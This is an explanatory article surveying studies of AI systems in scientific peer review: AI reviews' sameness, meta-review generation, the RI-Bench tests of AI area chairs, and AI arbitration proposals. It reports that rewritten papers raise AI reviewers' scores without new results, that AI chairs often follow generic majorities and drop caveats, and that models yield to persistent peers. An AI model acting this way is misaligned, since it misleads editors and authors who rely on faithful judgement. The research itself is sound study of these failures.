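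To measure diversity, the team converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the reviews are very similar. For a paper with three reviews, the team averaged the cosines of the three pairs. Across 60 papers submitted to ICLR's 2026 conference, the average similarity was 0.811 between human reviews of the same paper and 0.882 between AI reviews.

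AI reviews of different papers also resembled one another. Similarity across papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for human reviewers, partly because AI reviewers reuse questions that would fit almost any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

The effect was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR actually received. Detection software classed 21% of these as fully AI-generated, and their similarity across papers averaged 0.486, against 0.467 for the rest. Similar wording can hide different objections, but the gap in the 60-paper experiment widened when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern by matching individual criticisms.

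Suppose three human reviewers each have a 40% chance of missing an error, and they miss errors independently. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time. If three AI reviewers each have the same 40% chance but always miss the same errors, all three will miss it 40% of the time. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. An editor who counts three agreeing AI reviews as three independent opinions will be too confident in them. Baumann and colleagues answer those who defend AI reviewers as more consistent than humans by pointing out that different people's errors partly cancel out, while similar models tend to repeat the same error.

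For the second condition, the team had language models rewrite the 60 papers without any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. Most changes were to style, and the more substantial ones mostly added interpretations that the results did not support. Since authors can manipulate AI reviewers in other ways, an editor should not treat a favourable AI review as sufficient evidence that a paper is sound.

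Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores from human and AI reviews predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. The decision is an imperfect standard because area chairs had read the reviews before they made it. If they trusted the human reviews more, the human scores would predict their decisions better even if the AI reviews were just as accurate.

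### From finding objections to ranking them

Kim and colleagues mention that the medical journal *NEJM AI*, like AAAI, has introduced AI reviewers into a live editorial process, in a procedure called Fast Track. Whoever decides on a paper in such a process has to turn a list of objections into a verdict.

One AI review from Kim and colleagues' study shows how much work such a review can leave for the editor. The paper under review described a faster way to simulate molecular motion. The AI reviewer read the paper's code and noticed that it passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the matrix was close to singular, which can make the solver fail. It reported that the code crashed when given a singular matrix, and concluded that the method's reliability was unproven.

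An editor could have someone confirm the crash in a few minutes. Deciding whether it should hold up the paper is harder, because that depends on how close the authors' simulations come to the condition, how easily they could add a safeguard, and how heavily the paper relies on the claim that its method runs without supervision. A human reviewer of the same paper asked whether the method could speed up a more accurate kind of simulation that takes much more computation, and thought this would be an important achievement. The fault the AI reviewer found in the code and the possible use the human reviewer raised are both relevant to the decision, but neither reviewer explains how to weigh one against the other.

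AAAI's test with inserted errors gives a small example of the same difficulty. For four of the five kinds of error, the final review caught at least as many as the stage that specialised in them. For errors of significance, however, the specialised stage caught 53% and the final review 45%, because when GPT-5 combined its findings into one review, it left out some errors it had already found.

An editor can cope with a badly ordered list if it is short, but Li describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing. Journals normally expect authors to answer every point, so unless the editor removes some, the authors may spend weeks on objections that would not have affected the decision. AAAI did not require authors to answer its AI reviews point by point. Li knows of no study that has tested AI reviews in a realistic cycle of review and reply.

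NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that comes closer to the editor's needs. According to Baumann and colleagues, it randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with more structured help from one. Area chairs, who have to use the reviews, then assess them without knowing how the reviewers produced them. However, a review that an area chair rates highly may still lead to a bad decision.

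The paper was the only submission-specific input to AAAI's system, so even a better model would have had difficulty ranking objections for an area chair. The input did not show whether a human reviewer had already raised the same flaw or whether the authors had an answer to it. To test whether a model can identify the objection that should decide the outcome, researchers would also have to give it the other reviews and the authors' reply.

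## Summarising the reviews

A program that drafts meta-reviews condenses the human reviews, and often the authors' reply and the discussion, none of which AAAI's AI reviewer had, into a short text for the area chair. Some of these programs settle the reviewers' disagreements themselves, while others only show the area chair where the reviewers disagree.

### What a fluent summary can lose

Suppose two reviewers assess a paper on a new way to predict blood pressure. The first scores it 8 out of 10 and writes, "The experiments are thorough and the gains are large. I did not check the proof of Theorem 2." The second scores it 5 and writes, "The paper is clear, but Theorem 2 assumes independent measurements, and the authors measured the same patients repeatedly." The authors reply with results from two more hospitals, where they also measured each patient repeatedly.

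A program might summarise the reviews and the response to them as follows: "The reviewers praise the thorough experiments and clear writing. One questions an assumption of Theorem 2, and the authors have responded with additional results." Every statement is true, but the area chair cannot tell from the summary that the paper's main supporter never checked the theorem, or that the new results do not answer the objection.

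The first omission is a limit that the reviewer stated. A program can easily drop it because it concerns the reviewer rather than the paper. The second is harder to avoid because nobody wrote down that the objection was unanswered. A program has to compare the objection with the reply to discover this, rather than shorten each text separately.

### From shortening to consolidating

The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) says the earliest systems, from around 2020, picked out important passages, predicted whether the paper would be accepted, and wrote a meta-review to fit the prediction. *Summarizing Multiple Documents with Conversational Structure for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Hovy and Lau, 2023) treats the task as multi-document summarisation, which condenses several texts on one subject. Its dataset, PeerSum, pairs human meta-reviews with the reviews, the discussions and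 the paper's abstract. Li, Hovy and Lau trained a model, RAMMER, to write the meta-review from these sources. RAMMER uses the structure of the conversation and was also trained to predict details such as the reviewers' ratings. It did better than other models on automatic measures, but all of them did poorly when the sources conflicted.

Automatic measures can easily hide that weakness. The most common one, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a draft shares with the human meta-review, so "the proof is correct" and "the proof is not correct" score as nearly identical.

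Li, Lau and Hovy (2024), in *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation*, tried to model what an area chair does with conflicting opinions. They proposed three layers:

1. Input: the reviews and the discussions between reviewers and authors.
2. Consolidation: the area chair picks out each judgement, sorts the judgements by aspect, such as novelty or soundness, and forms an overall opinion on each aspect.
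3. Generation: the area chair writes a meta-review that expresses those opinions.

For each judgement, the team recorded what it was about, how positive or negative it was, and how well its author had justified it. Two doctoral students did this by hand for 30 papers, taking about an hour per paper. The sources averaged about 4,260 words and the meta-reviews about 150, so a meta-review has to leave out most of what reviewers and authors write.

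The team also found that 23.7% of the decisions in PeerSum differed from what a majority vote based on the ratings would predict. In one case, the reviewers called a paper's novelty low or limited, and the authors replied that both the steps and their combination were new. The area chair decided that the steps were not new but their use on this problem was, a conclusion that could not be reached by counting positive and negative opinions.

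Models that followed the three layers wrote better meta-reviews than models given a simple instruction, though the team focused mainly on whether a draft expressed the right overall sentiment. In the blood pressure example, a draft could correctly report mixed opinions on soundness without mentioning the repeated measurements. GPT-4, which extracted judgements for the later experiments, agreed moderately with the two students on reviews but poorly on discussions. That is a serious weakness, because an area chair learns from the discussion whether the authors have answered an objection.

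Hossain, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Meta-Reviewers' Assistants*, had the more modest goal of helping the area chair understand the reviewers' different perspectives. They asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2, all now several generations old, to summarise those perspectives, varied the type and level of the instructions, and studied the drafts qualitatively. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the models, tested on 40 ICLR papers, summarised several perspectives usefully but struggled with nuanced judgement calls. The survey describes a similar weakness in language models generally, which often produce "diluted compromises" when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution.

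### Giving better-argued opinions more weight

One remedy is to tell the model which opinions deserve more influence, as the system in *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does. A language model first extracts opinions from the reviews and sorts them by aspect. An aspect counts as conflicting if it has at least one positive and one negative opinion. In the study's data, reviewers conflicted over soundness in 42% of papers and over how far the work advanced its field in 65%.

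GPT-4o-mini then rates each opinion from 1 to 5 on how specific, rational, justified and academically plausible it is. The system rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them into a support score. When opinions on an aspect conflict, an opinion that scores at least 0.5 keeps its full weight of 1, and one that scores lower gets less. The system multiplies this weight by a score for the quality of the whole review, then gives the opinions and their weights to another model, which writes the meta-review.

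Suppose one reviewer writes only "Step 4 of the proof is wrong", while another explains at length why the proof is elegant. The objection might score 4 for specificity, 3 for rationality, 1 for justification and 3 for plausibility, which gives it a support score of 0.44. If it is the only opinion on soundness with a support score below 0.5, and the praise scores above 0.5, the formula gives the objection a weight of 0.5 and the praise a weight of 1. Multiplying these by review-quality scores of 0.6 for the first reviewer and 0.9 for the second gives final weights of 0.3 and 0.9. The praise then counts three times as much as the objection, even if step 4 is wrong.

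This weighting can jump, although Wang and colleagues describe it as smooth. One more point for justification would raise the objection's support score to 0.5 and double its weight.

The team's human evaluation shows that readability is a poor guide to the quality of a meta-review. Two annotators rated drafts by five systems for 104 papers, without knowing which system had written each draft. Average scores for coherence ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94 out of 5, while those for recognising disagreement among the reviewers ranged from 2.43 to 4.56. The new system came first for recognising disagreement, Li and colleagues' framework came second with 3.64, and two of Hossain and colleagues' prompts came last. GPT-4o, judging the same papers, also put the new system first for recognising and resolving conflicts, but it rated an older method slightly higher for basing its conclusions on the reviews,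 at 3.92 against 3.85.

These are good results for handling disagreement, but they do not show that the system sided with the right reviewer. The annotators judged whether it had resolved conflicts coherently and reasonably, and the support scores measure how well an opinion is argued. The system takes only the reviews as input, so it cannot look at step 4 and does only half of what synthesis requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could underemphasise a minority opinion that identifies an important flaw.

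### Summaries of the discussion at AAAI

AAAI included AI summaries in the second phase of reviewing for its 2026 conference. Papers that reached this phase received further human reviews, the authors replied, and the reviewers discussed the paper. A senior program committee member then received an AI summary of the reviews and the points of discussion, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). AAAI tells authors that these members consider the reviews, scores, author response and discussion before they recommend a decision. When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) said that the summaries would help highlight where the reviewers agreed and disagreed, and that they would contain no scores and trigger no automatic decisions.

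AAAI also promised a comprehensive analysis of the pilot, but there seems to be no published evaluation of the summaries. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025) describes the accompanying study as a comparison of human and AI review reports. Biswas and colleagues' questionnaire was about individual reviews, and for papers in the second phase it went out at the start of the authors' reply period, before there was any discussion to summarise. Some respondents wrote that they liked the idea of AI "metalevel summaries", but Biswas and colleagues class this as a general opinion about AI in peer review, not a comment on the pilot.

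A summary of a discussion can influence a decision more directly than one extra review can. An area chair who receives a bad AI review still has the human reviews, but a senior member who relies on a bad summary may never open the discussion. Checking the summary for omissions requires reading the full discussion, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. A useful trial would give the summary to some senior members and only the original discussion to others, then compare how often each group overlooked an unanswered objection.

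### Showing disagreement without settling it

When reviewers disagree, a program can settle the disagreement and give the area chair one position, or it can display the conflicting comments, perhaps sorted or marked. Mistakes are easier to recover from when the comments are displayed, because the area chair can still read one that was badly labelled. However, the area chair then has more to read and still has to decide.

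The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes several resources for comparing and summarising reviews. Kumar and colleagues assembled ContraSciView, a collection of reviews for detecting contradictions between pairs of them. Darrin and colleagues devised a score that separates the points reviewers share from those only one reviewer makes. MetaWriter extracts the reviewers' key arguments.

A contradiction detector would find nothing in the reviews of the blood pressure paper, because the reviewer who praised the experiments did not say whether the theorem held. But the score for unusual points might well pick out the objection about repeated measurements, since only one reviewer raised it.

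Another recent approach, which *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* credits to Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), makes meta-reviewing a dialogue based on the documents. An area chair could, for example, ask whether anyone had checked Theorem 2, but would have to think of the question first.

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) labels each review comment by its function. An assessment checks the paper against its own claims or the standards of its field, as when a reviewer says someone else had already proposed the method. A calibration judges how much the contribution matters or whether it suits the venue, as when a reviewer says the paper is not novel enough for the conference. Both comments concern novelty, but authors can answer the first by showing how their method differs, while for the second they have to explain why the difference matters.

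Three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) labelled 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Each model labelled every comment three times, and a vote settled the final label. The models saw the reviews, the scores and each paper's title, abstract and keywords, but not its full text. The labels therefore describe the kind of comment, not whether the comment is right.

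The models agreed well on whether a comment was an assessment or a calibration, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.75 and 0.77 for each pair of models (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on whether a reviewer had given evidence for a judgement of value, with an average kappa of 0.33. Na and Kim conclude that software can reliably label comments as assessments or calibrations, but that people need to check its labels for evidence.

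Five people labelled a separate set of 470 comments, and the models' final label matched the people's most common label 90% of the time. But the people had classed 86% of the comments as assessments, so a program that always answered "assessment" would have matched 86% of the time. The people agreed with only 42 of the 75 labels where the models called a comment a calibration, so an area chair who used the labels to find judgements of value would also get many other comments. Even so, the models agreed with the people's majority (a kappa of 0.63) about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.56 on average).

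The labels show a gap in some reviews that a summary would probably leave out. In 17% of the reviews, the models found no explicit judgement of the paper's value, so the reviewer had listed merits and faults without saying how much they mattered. The true share may be higher, because the models overuse the calibration label, which marks such judgements. In the 47 reviews that people also labelled, people found no such judgement in 14, while the models found none in 7.

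Na and Kim sketch a dashboard that would show area chairs these labels beside the original comments and mark the labels the models disagreed on. It would not give a verdict or rank papers. Their example is a paper with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. One reviewer doubted that the method's weak gains justified its added complexity, and the authors replied that it cut errors by over 30% for about 30% more computation. The dashboard would show the concern and the reply together and mark the concern as partly resolved.

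The area chair in the blood pressure example needed this, but Na and Kim matched the replies to the concerns and judged the outcome by hand. They have not tested whether such a dashboard would change anyone's decisions.

### When the verdict does not follow from the text

If a program goes on to recommend a decision, the area chair also needs to know whether the recommendation follows from the text before it. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. The benchmark covers writing a single review, not merging several, and divides the review into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision. The team ran the full set of tests on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, using papers from three collections of peer reviews. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each part supported the next.

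Qwen's critiques scored about 4 for how well they fitted its summaries, and its suggestions fitted its critiques almost perfectly. But its decisions scored only 1.3 to 1.4 for how well the critiques and suggestions supported them. An area chair reading such a review would find a sensible argument followed by a decision that did not depend on it.

The team also compared how well Qwen predicted decisions from different materials, scoring it from 0 to 1 with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. Qwen scored 0.24 to 0.35 from the paper alone, 0.50 to 0.56 from its own summary, critique and suggestions, and 0.65 to 0.72 from human-written ones. The human texts had an advantage because reviewers' opinions had helped determine many of the decisions. Surprisingly, adding the paper to the human texts lowered the score in all three collections.

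In a further test, Yuan and colleagues added a statement in favour of rejection to Qwen's otherwise unchanged critique. When Qwen also had the paper, which normally made it lean heavily towards acceptance, this addition changed about 99% of its decisions. The faults listed in the critique had mostly failed to change them, so Qwen seems to have responded much more to an explicit verdict than to the reasons for it.

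The other five models, including GPT-4.1, were given only the prediction tests, and all six are well behind current models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would perform, but the test would be easy to repeat on one. If newer models behave the same way, a summary that ends with "the reviewers view the paper positively" could determine a program's recommendation regardless of the objections before it.

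## Weighing the reviewers' objections

Suppose a paper describes a program that detects early lung disease in chest scans with 94% accuracy. Four reviewers score it 7, 7, 8 and 3 out of 10. The first three call the method sensible and the results strong. The fourth writes that the authors split the data by scan rather than by patient, so scans of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data. If that is true, the program may have learned to recognise patients instead of disease, and the 94% is very weak evidence that it would work on new patients.

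### Three supporters and one critic

The four scores average 6.25. If the conference decided by aggregating the reviewers' judgments, it would accept the paper, whether it required an average of at least 6 or let the reviewers vote.

Giving the critic's score more weight would not make aggregation reliable, because the organisers would have to fix the weight in advance, and the right weight depends on whether the objection is true. If the training and test data share patients, the other three scores hardly matter. Otherwise, the 3 rests on a mistake, and the remaining scores average 7.33. If the critic's score has more than one and a third times the weight of each other score, the average falls below 6 and the paper fails, whether or not the objection is true.

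An area chair who practises synthesis looks up how the authors divided the data or, if the paper does not explain it, asks them. This may take only a few minutes.

When an objection is harder to check, the supporters' silence is also evidence, and its weight depends on how closely they looked. Suppose the chair thinks an alleged overlap is as likely to be real as not, and that each of three supporters would have noticed a real one 20% of the time. If they miss things independently, all three would miss it 51% of the time, so their silence lowers the chance that it is real only from 50% to 34%. If each would have noticed it 80% of the time, their silence lowers the chance to below 1%. Three supporters should therefore usually outweigh one critic if they describe how they checked the data, but not if they wrote only general praise.

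### Telling weighing from counting

Comparing an AI area chair's decisions with those of human chairs cannot show whether the AI weighed the reviewers' arguments, because it could match most of the human decisions just by counting the reviewers' votes. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (2020) found that decisions at ICLR differed from the majority of reviewers in only 14.8% of cases.

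*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the submission fixed and changing the reviews. Its benchmark, RI-Bench, tests "role integrity", meaning whether an AI agent in a senior role does its duty towards the material that others send it. For an area chair, that duty is to synthesise the reviews.

For the main test, they took 118 papers from ICLR's 2024 to 2026 conferences, 58 accepted and 60 rejected, with the authors' original replies. Claude Sonnet 5 read each paper and wrote new specific reviews, which cite the paper's own sections, comparisons or numbers, and new generic ones, which would fit almost any paper. Three people rated a sample for specificity, giving the specific reviews an average of 4.72 out of 5 and the generic ones 2.29.

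Each paper then had two sets of four reviews. In the control set, three specific reviews supported ICLR's real decision and one generic review opposed it. In the adversarial set, three generic reviews opposed the real decision and one specific review supported it. The scores in those three generic reviews were 3, 3 and 2 for an accepted paper and 7, 7 and 8 for a rejected one, the same scores that the lung disease paper's supporters gave.

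A language model acting as area chair read the paper, the reviews and the reply, and wrote a meta-review with a recommendation. The same model, acting as program chair, then received the meta-review and all the earlier material and made the final decision. Xie and colleagues measured how often that decision matched the generic majority.

### What the AI chairs decided

Across eight models, the final decision followed the generic majority 48% of the time, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The direction of the majority made little difference overall. The models followed three favourable generic reviews of a rejected paper 46% of the time, and three unfavourable ones of an accepted paper 50% of the time.

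Random variation between runs cannot explain this. Across both versions of the instructions, 621 decisions that had matched ICLR's under the control reviews switched to the generic majority under the adversarial ones, and only 5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases the models had not overlooked the dissenting review either, because in a typical run they opened every file they had.

The basic instructions gave the models only a role and a task. A second version listed the role's duties. It told the area chair to combine arguments "by evidential quality, not by counting votes" and to deal with serious minority concerns, and the program chair to override a recommendation based only on a vote count. With this version, the models followed the generic majority only 28% of the time.

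| Model | Followed generic majority, basic instructions | Followed generic majority, duties listed | Disagreed with ICLR from the paper alone, basic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 35% |
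| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 25% |
| All eight | 48% | 28% | 31% |

When the majority's reviews were the specific ones and agreed with ICLR, the list of duties lowered the models' agreement with the majority from 99% to 91%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 97% to 83%. Part of the improvement may therefore be a general tendency to side against majorities, which an area chair should not have when the majority has the better arguments.

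A conference could not choose a safe model by its general ability either. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on an independent capability index but followed generic majorities more often than any other model.

### How much of this was the reviews

A model may side with the majority because it reached the same opinion from reading the paper. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues gave the models the paper without the reviews or the reply. Under the basic instructions, the models disagreed with ICLR's decision 31% of the time. In the adversarial set, disagreeing with ICLR meant siding with the generic majority, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. For GLM-5.3, they account for 47 of its 71 points (the figures are rounded). When the instructions listed the duties, the extra points from the reviews disappeared.

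Claude Opus 5 showed no excess disagreement, since it disagreed with ICLR on 20% of papers whether or not it saw the adversarial reviews. Opus did not get this result by ignoring reviewers, because its agreement with ICLR rose from 80% with the paper alone to 98% when three specific reviews supported ICLR's decision. It seems to have used the specific reviews without being swayed by the number of generic ones.

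When every numerical score was removed, the models followed the majority only three points less often, so they were responding mainly to the opinions in the text. When two specific reviews disagreed with two generic ones, the models sided with the specific reviews in 86% of decisions if those reviews supported ICLR's decision and 51% if they opposed it. From the paper alone, the models reached the same verdicts 69% and 31% of the time. They could evidently recognise a better-supported argument when the sides were equal in number.

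That ability weakened as the majority grew. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, a single specific dissenting review lost to two generic reviews 28% of the time, to three 53% of the time and to four 62% of the time. Another reviewer's failure to notice a flaw is some evidence against it, but generic reviews give little sign that their writers looked, so such a steep rise suggests that the models were counting reviews more than weighing their content.

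Xie and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on 119 other ICLR papers, keeping the real three-to-one split in scores. They changed only which side had the specific reviews and which had the generic ones. The decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. Of the 20 that changed, 12 moved towards the minority when it had the specific reviews and 8 moved the other way.

Better arguments made almost no difference to the models' decisions. This result is less damaging than it first appears, because the paper was the same in both versions, and a chair who has checked it should not change a decision merely because one side has become more detailed. The models' decisions matched ICLR's 76% to 78% of the time, and the majority's votes matched ICLR's decisions 78% of the time. A model could have produced these figures either by relying on the votes or by judging the paper for itself, so the team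 invented votes for the main test.

The program-chair agent, the second tier, rarely corrected the area-chair agent, the first. Under the basic instructions, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases in the main test's adversarial set.

### Checking facts and keeping caveats

RI-Bench also tests models as judges and as chairs of parliamentary committees. For the court test, the team took 120 US Supreme Court cases and inserted a false procedural fact, such as the wrong outcome in the lower court, into one side's argument. The models could find the correct fact in the case record, and only 2.9% of their rulings repeated the error. But the cases are public, so the models may have remembered some of them instead of checking the record.

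In the parliamentary test, models used witnesses' written evidence to write reports for 120 British inquiries. The team had added two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region, to one claim by each of two witnesses. Across both versions of the instructions, the models left out both limitations for 39% of the claims they cited. The exact rate is uncertain because human annotators disagreed widely about when a report had kept a limitation.

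The blood pressure summary left out a limitation of the same kind as the supporter's remark about the unchecked proof. But the court result suggests that models can reject a false statement when the record plainly contradicts it. The objection to the lung disease paper should be one of the easier ones for a model to handle, if the paper states how the authors divided their data.

### Was the majority wrong?

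In the main test, the generic majority always opposed ICLR's decision, but it was not necessarily wrong. Conference decisions are noisy, so a second committee might have decided differently. Xie and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing accepted papers with average scores of at least 6.5 and rejected papers with average scores of at most 4.5. They still treat the decisions only as reference points, not as measures of the papers' quality.

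The reviews are a bigger problem. A model wrote them to argue for a side the team had chosen, and an objection can be specific but wrong. The authors also wrote their replies to the original reviewers, so the replies may address objections that aren't in the new reviews and miss some that are.

A small pilot in the study's appendix makes this concern more serious. Two machine-learning annotators read four of the papers and checked the main points made by the lone dissenter and one majority reviewer. The annotators rated 13 and 11 of the dissenter's 16 points accurate, respectively, compared with 10 and 5 of the majority reviewer's 16. Yet when they judged each side as a whole, one annotator thought the majority better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three.

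Four papers are too few to overturn the main result, but they are enough to question whether an ideal chair would always have sided with the dissenter. The 48% is therefore best read as how often models sided with a generic majority, which may sometimes have been right. The comparison with the paper-only decisions is stronger evidence of a fault, because it shows that the reviews led most models to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached. It is not decisive, though, because human chairs also change their minds after reading reviews, as they are supposed to.

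### Human chairs and the lone dissenter

The study has no human baseline. People labelled the models' rulings and reports and rated the reviews, but no experienced area chair decided on the same papers using the same reviews. The study therefore cannot show whether 48% is worse than what a tired area chair with thirteen papers to finish would achieve.

Its 119 papers with real votes give an indirect hint about human chairs. ICLR's decision matched the initial majority on 78% of them and the lone dissenter on the other 22% or so. But the votes are the reviewers' initial scores, and some reviewers may have changed their minds after the authors replied, so a dissenter who won may no longer have been alone. In 80 of the 119 cases, the dissenter was the one who favoured the paper, the reverse of the lung disease example.

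*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect of reviewer disagreement in 23,444 papers from ICLR's 2017 to 2025 records. Among papers with average scores above 6, scores were more spread out for rejected papers than for accepted ones. The team suggests that one strongly negative review could override otherwise high scores. That may be so, but the same pattern could appear if chairs looked only at averages. A paper with an average just above 6 has more room for a very low score than one with an average of 8, and is also more likely to be rejected.

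Better evidence that human chairs respond to the text of reviews comes from papers whose scores averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted 18.8% of those whose reviews were classified by software as mostly negative in tone, and 35.4% of those with mostly positive reviews. The reviewers' stated confidence made almost no difference.

Chairs who openly disagree with reviewers seem to do so more often to accept a paper than to reject it. *MReD* (2021), a dataset of meta-reviews with labelled passages, found that among borderline papers, such disagreement was about four times as common in the meta-reviews of accepted papers as in those of rejected ones. The critic of the lung disease paper would need a chair to disagree with the reviewers and reject it, which is the less common case.

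In 2023, Arous, Kennard and colleagues interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs at ICLR (*Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, 2026). When reviewers disagreed, 18 of the chairs relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers took part in the discussion. Five relied on the reviewers whose expertise was closest to the paper, and three used the authors' replies to judge the reviews.

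These chairs would probably say they would listen to a dissenting reviewer who made a specific objection, but they might not have time to check it. They reported spending anywhere from about ten minutes to several hours on a paper. Fourteen used their own seniority and judgement and tended to review papers themselves. Others were reluctant to read the papers at all and tried to decide from the reviewers' consensus and the arguments that convinced them. Five worried about whether they were entitled to overrule reviewers, especially when the reviewers agreed.

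Interviews show what people think they do, and those who volunteer for an interview about the job may take it more seriously than most. Still, the chairs' answers ranged from checking the dissenter's claim to something close to counting votes, so "a human chair" is not a single standard against which to measure an AI.

Arous and colleagues showed the chairs a mock-up of a tool that coloured each argument by topic and marked it with a plus or a minus. Most liked it, but several feared that it would turn the decision into a count of pros and cons.

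### Letting both sides argue

An AI chair in RI-Bench receives a finished set of documents and cannot ask anybody a question. In *DOGE* (2025), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu propose a different arrangement, in which the reviewer and the author stop trying to persuade each other and both try to persuade an AI arbitrator. Their argument, as the Alignment journal explains it, is that judging a dispute in which both sides present their case requires much less ability than reviewing a paper. They rank four tasks by difficulty:

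- Level 1: arbitrating a discussion in which the reviewer and the author have both made their arguments.
- Level 2: auditing a review, which means finding its mistakes without such a discussion.
- Level 3: reviewing a paper.
- Level 4: writing the paper.

In the lung disease example, a reviewer has to read the whole paper and think to ask how the authors divided their data. An arbitrator starts with that question. The critic quotes the sentence that describes a random division of scans, the authors answer that each patient had only one scan, and the critic points to a table that lists 1,200 scans from 800 patients. The arbitrator then only has to compare two short passages.

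Allen-Zhu and Xu claim that the leading models of early 2025 were already reliable at level 1 and approaching level 2. If so, an AI that could not review a paper well might still settle arguments about one. The Alignment journal finds the idea provocative but worth taking seriously, and compares it to a result in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. An efficient checker who can only read a written proof can verify answers to problems in the class NP, while one who can also ask random questions of a powerful but untrusted prover can verify answers to every problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is larger.

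The comparison supports the general idea that questioning makes checking easier, but it does not show that an AI arbitrator would be reliable. In the mathematical setting, a lying prover will almost certainly fail, however clever the lie, but there is no such guarantee for a language model that reads an argument between two people.

The evidence for the proposal is also thin, because the experiments concern a single paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. One case can show that a model can follow a dispute and find a factual error in it, but not how often the model would be wrong or whether it would favour authors over reviewers. A proper test would need many disputes with known answers, including plenty in which the reviewer was right.

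RI-Bench's court test comes closer to this, although it was not designed for this purpose. The models rarely accepted one side's false statement, which supports Allen-Zhu and Xu on checkable facts. But under the basic instructions, only 9% of the rulings named the error and rejected it, while most just stated the correct fact. Claude Opus 5 named and rejected the error in 53% of its rulings, and in 84% when its instructions listed a judge's duties. Authors and reviewers who disagree would want an arbitrator to say which of them was wrong.

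### What an arbitrator would leave undecided

Arbitration works only if both sides take part. Of the 27 chairs whom Arous and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that reviewers often disengaged after submitting their reports, even when the chair sent reminders. Authors have a strong reason to keep arguing, because their careers depend on publication. One chair described authors who are polite to the reviewers but then try to discredit them to the chair.

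A lone critic is likely to face particularly determined authors. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) examined published papers with three reviewers, one of whom disagreed with the others. Authors were more likely to push back openly when the dissenter was harsh than when the dissenter was supportive. If the critic of the lung disease paper never replies, the arbitrator may hear only that each patient had one scan.

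The Alignment journal suggests that a good arbitrator could press for details early and raise likely counterarguments itself. This might rescue the critic's objection and could also shorten the discussion. But a program that supplies an absent reviewer's arguments is doing much of the reviewer's work, which Allen-Zhu and Xu place two levels higher.

An arbitrator might also believe the more persistent side. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) in which simulated peers persuaded models to abandon correct answers much more easily than wrong ones. A journal could reduce this risk by requiring the arbitrator to quote the passage that settles each dispute, so an editor could check it. According to the Alignment journal, a small journal would have few enough disputes to audit its arbitrator carefully.

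Even a perfect arbitrator would settle only the disputes that someone had raised. If all four reviewers had missed the shared patients, the arbitrator would have nothing to settle. A paper with several disputes would also need someone to decide which of them mattered, since the authors might win four minor arguments and lose the one their main claim depends on.

The Alignment journal expects arbitration to suit factual disputes much better than disagreements about a paper's importance, which often depend on a "taste" that experts acquire slowly and may be unable to put into words. Suppose the arbitrator finds that the critic was right, and the authors split the data again by patient and report 86% accuracy. The critic and the authors might then agree on every fact in the paper and still disagree about whether a program with that accuracy is worth publishing.

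## How AI accept and reject decisions compare with human ones

Researchers usually evaluate a model's accept and reject decisions by comparing them with the conference's own. The better systems agree with the conference on roughly 70% to 80% of papers. That figure is hard to interpret because human committees also disagree with one another, and because a program that rejects every paper can sometimes agree with the conference just as often.

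### GPT-4o as area chair

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, along with the conference's rating scales, and had it write meta-reviews with decisions. GPT-4o's decisions matched ICLR's on 72.6% of the papers, but it accepted far fewer papers than ICLR did.

| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected |
|---|---|---|
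| GPT-4o accepted | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o rejected | 63 | 123 |

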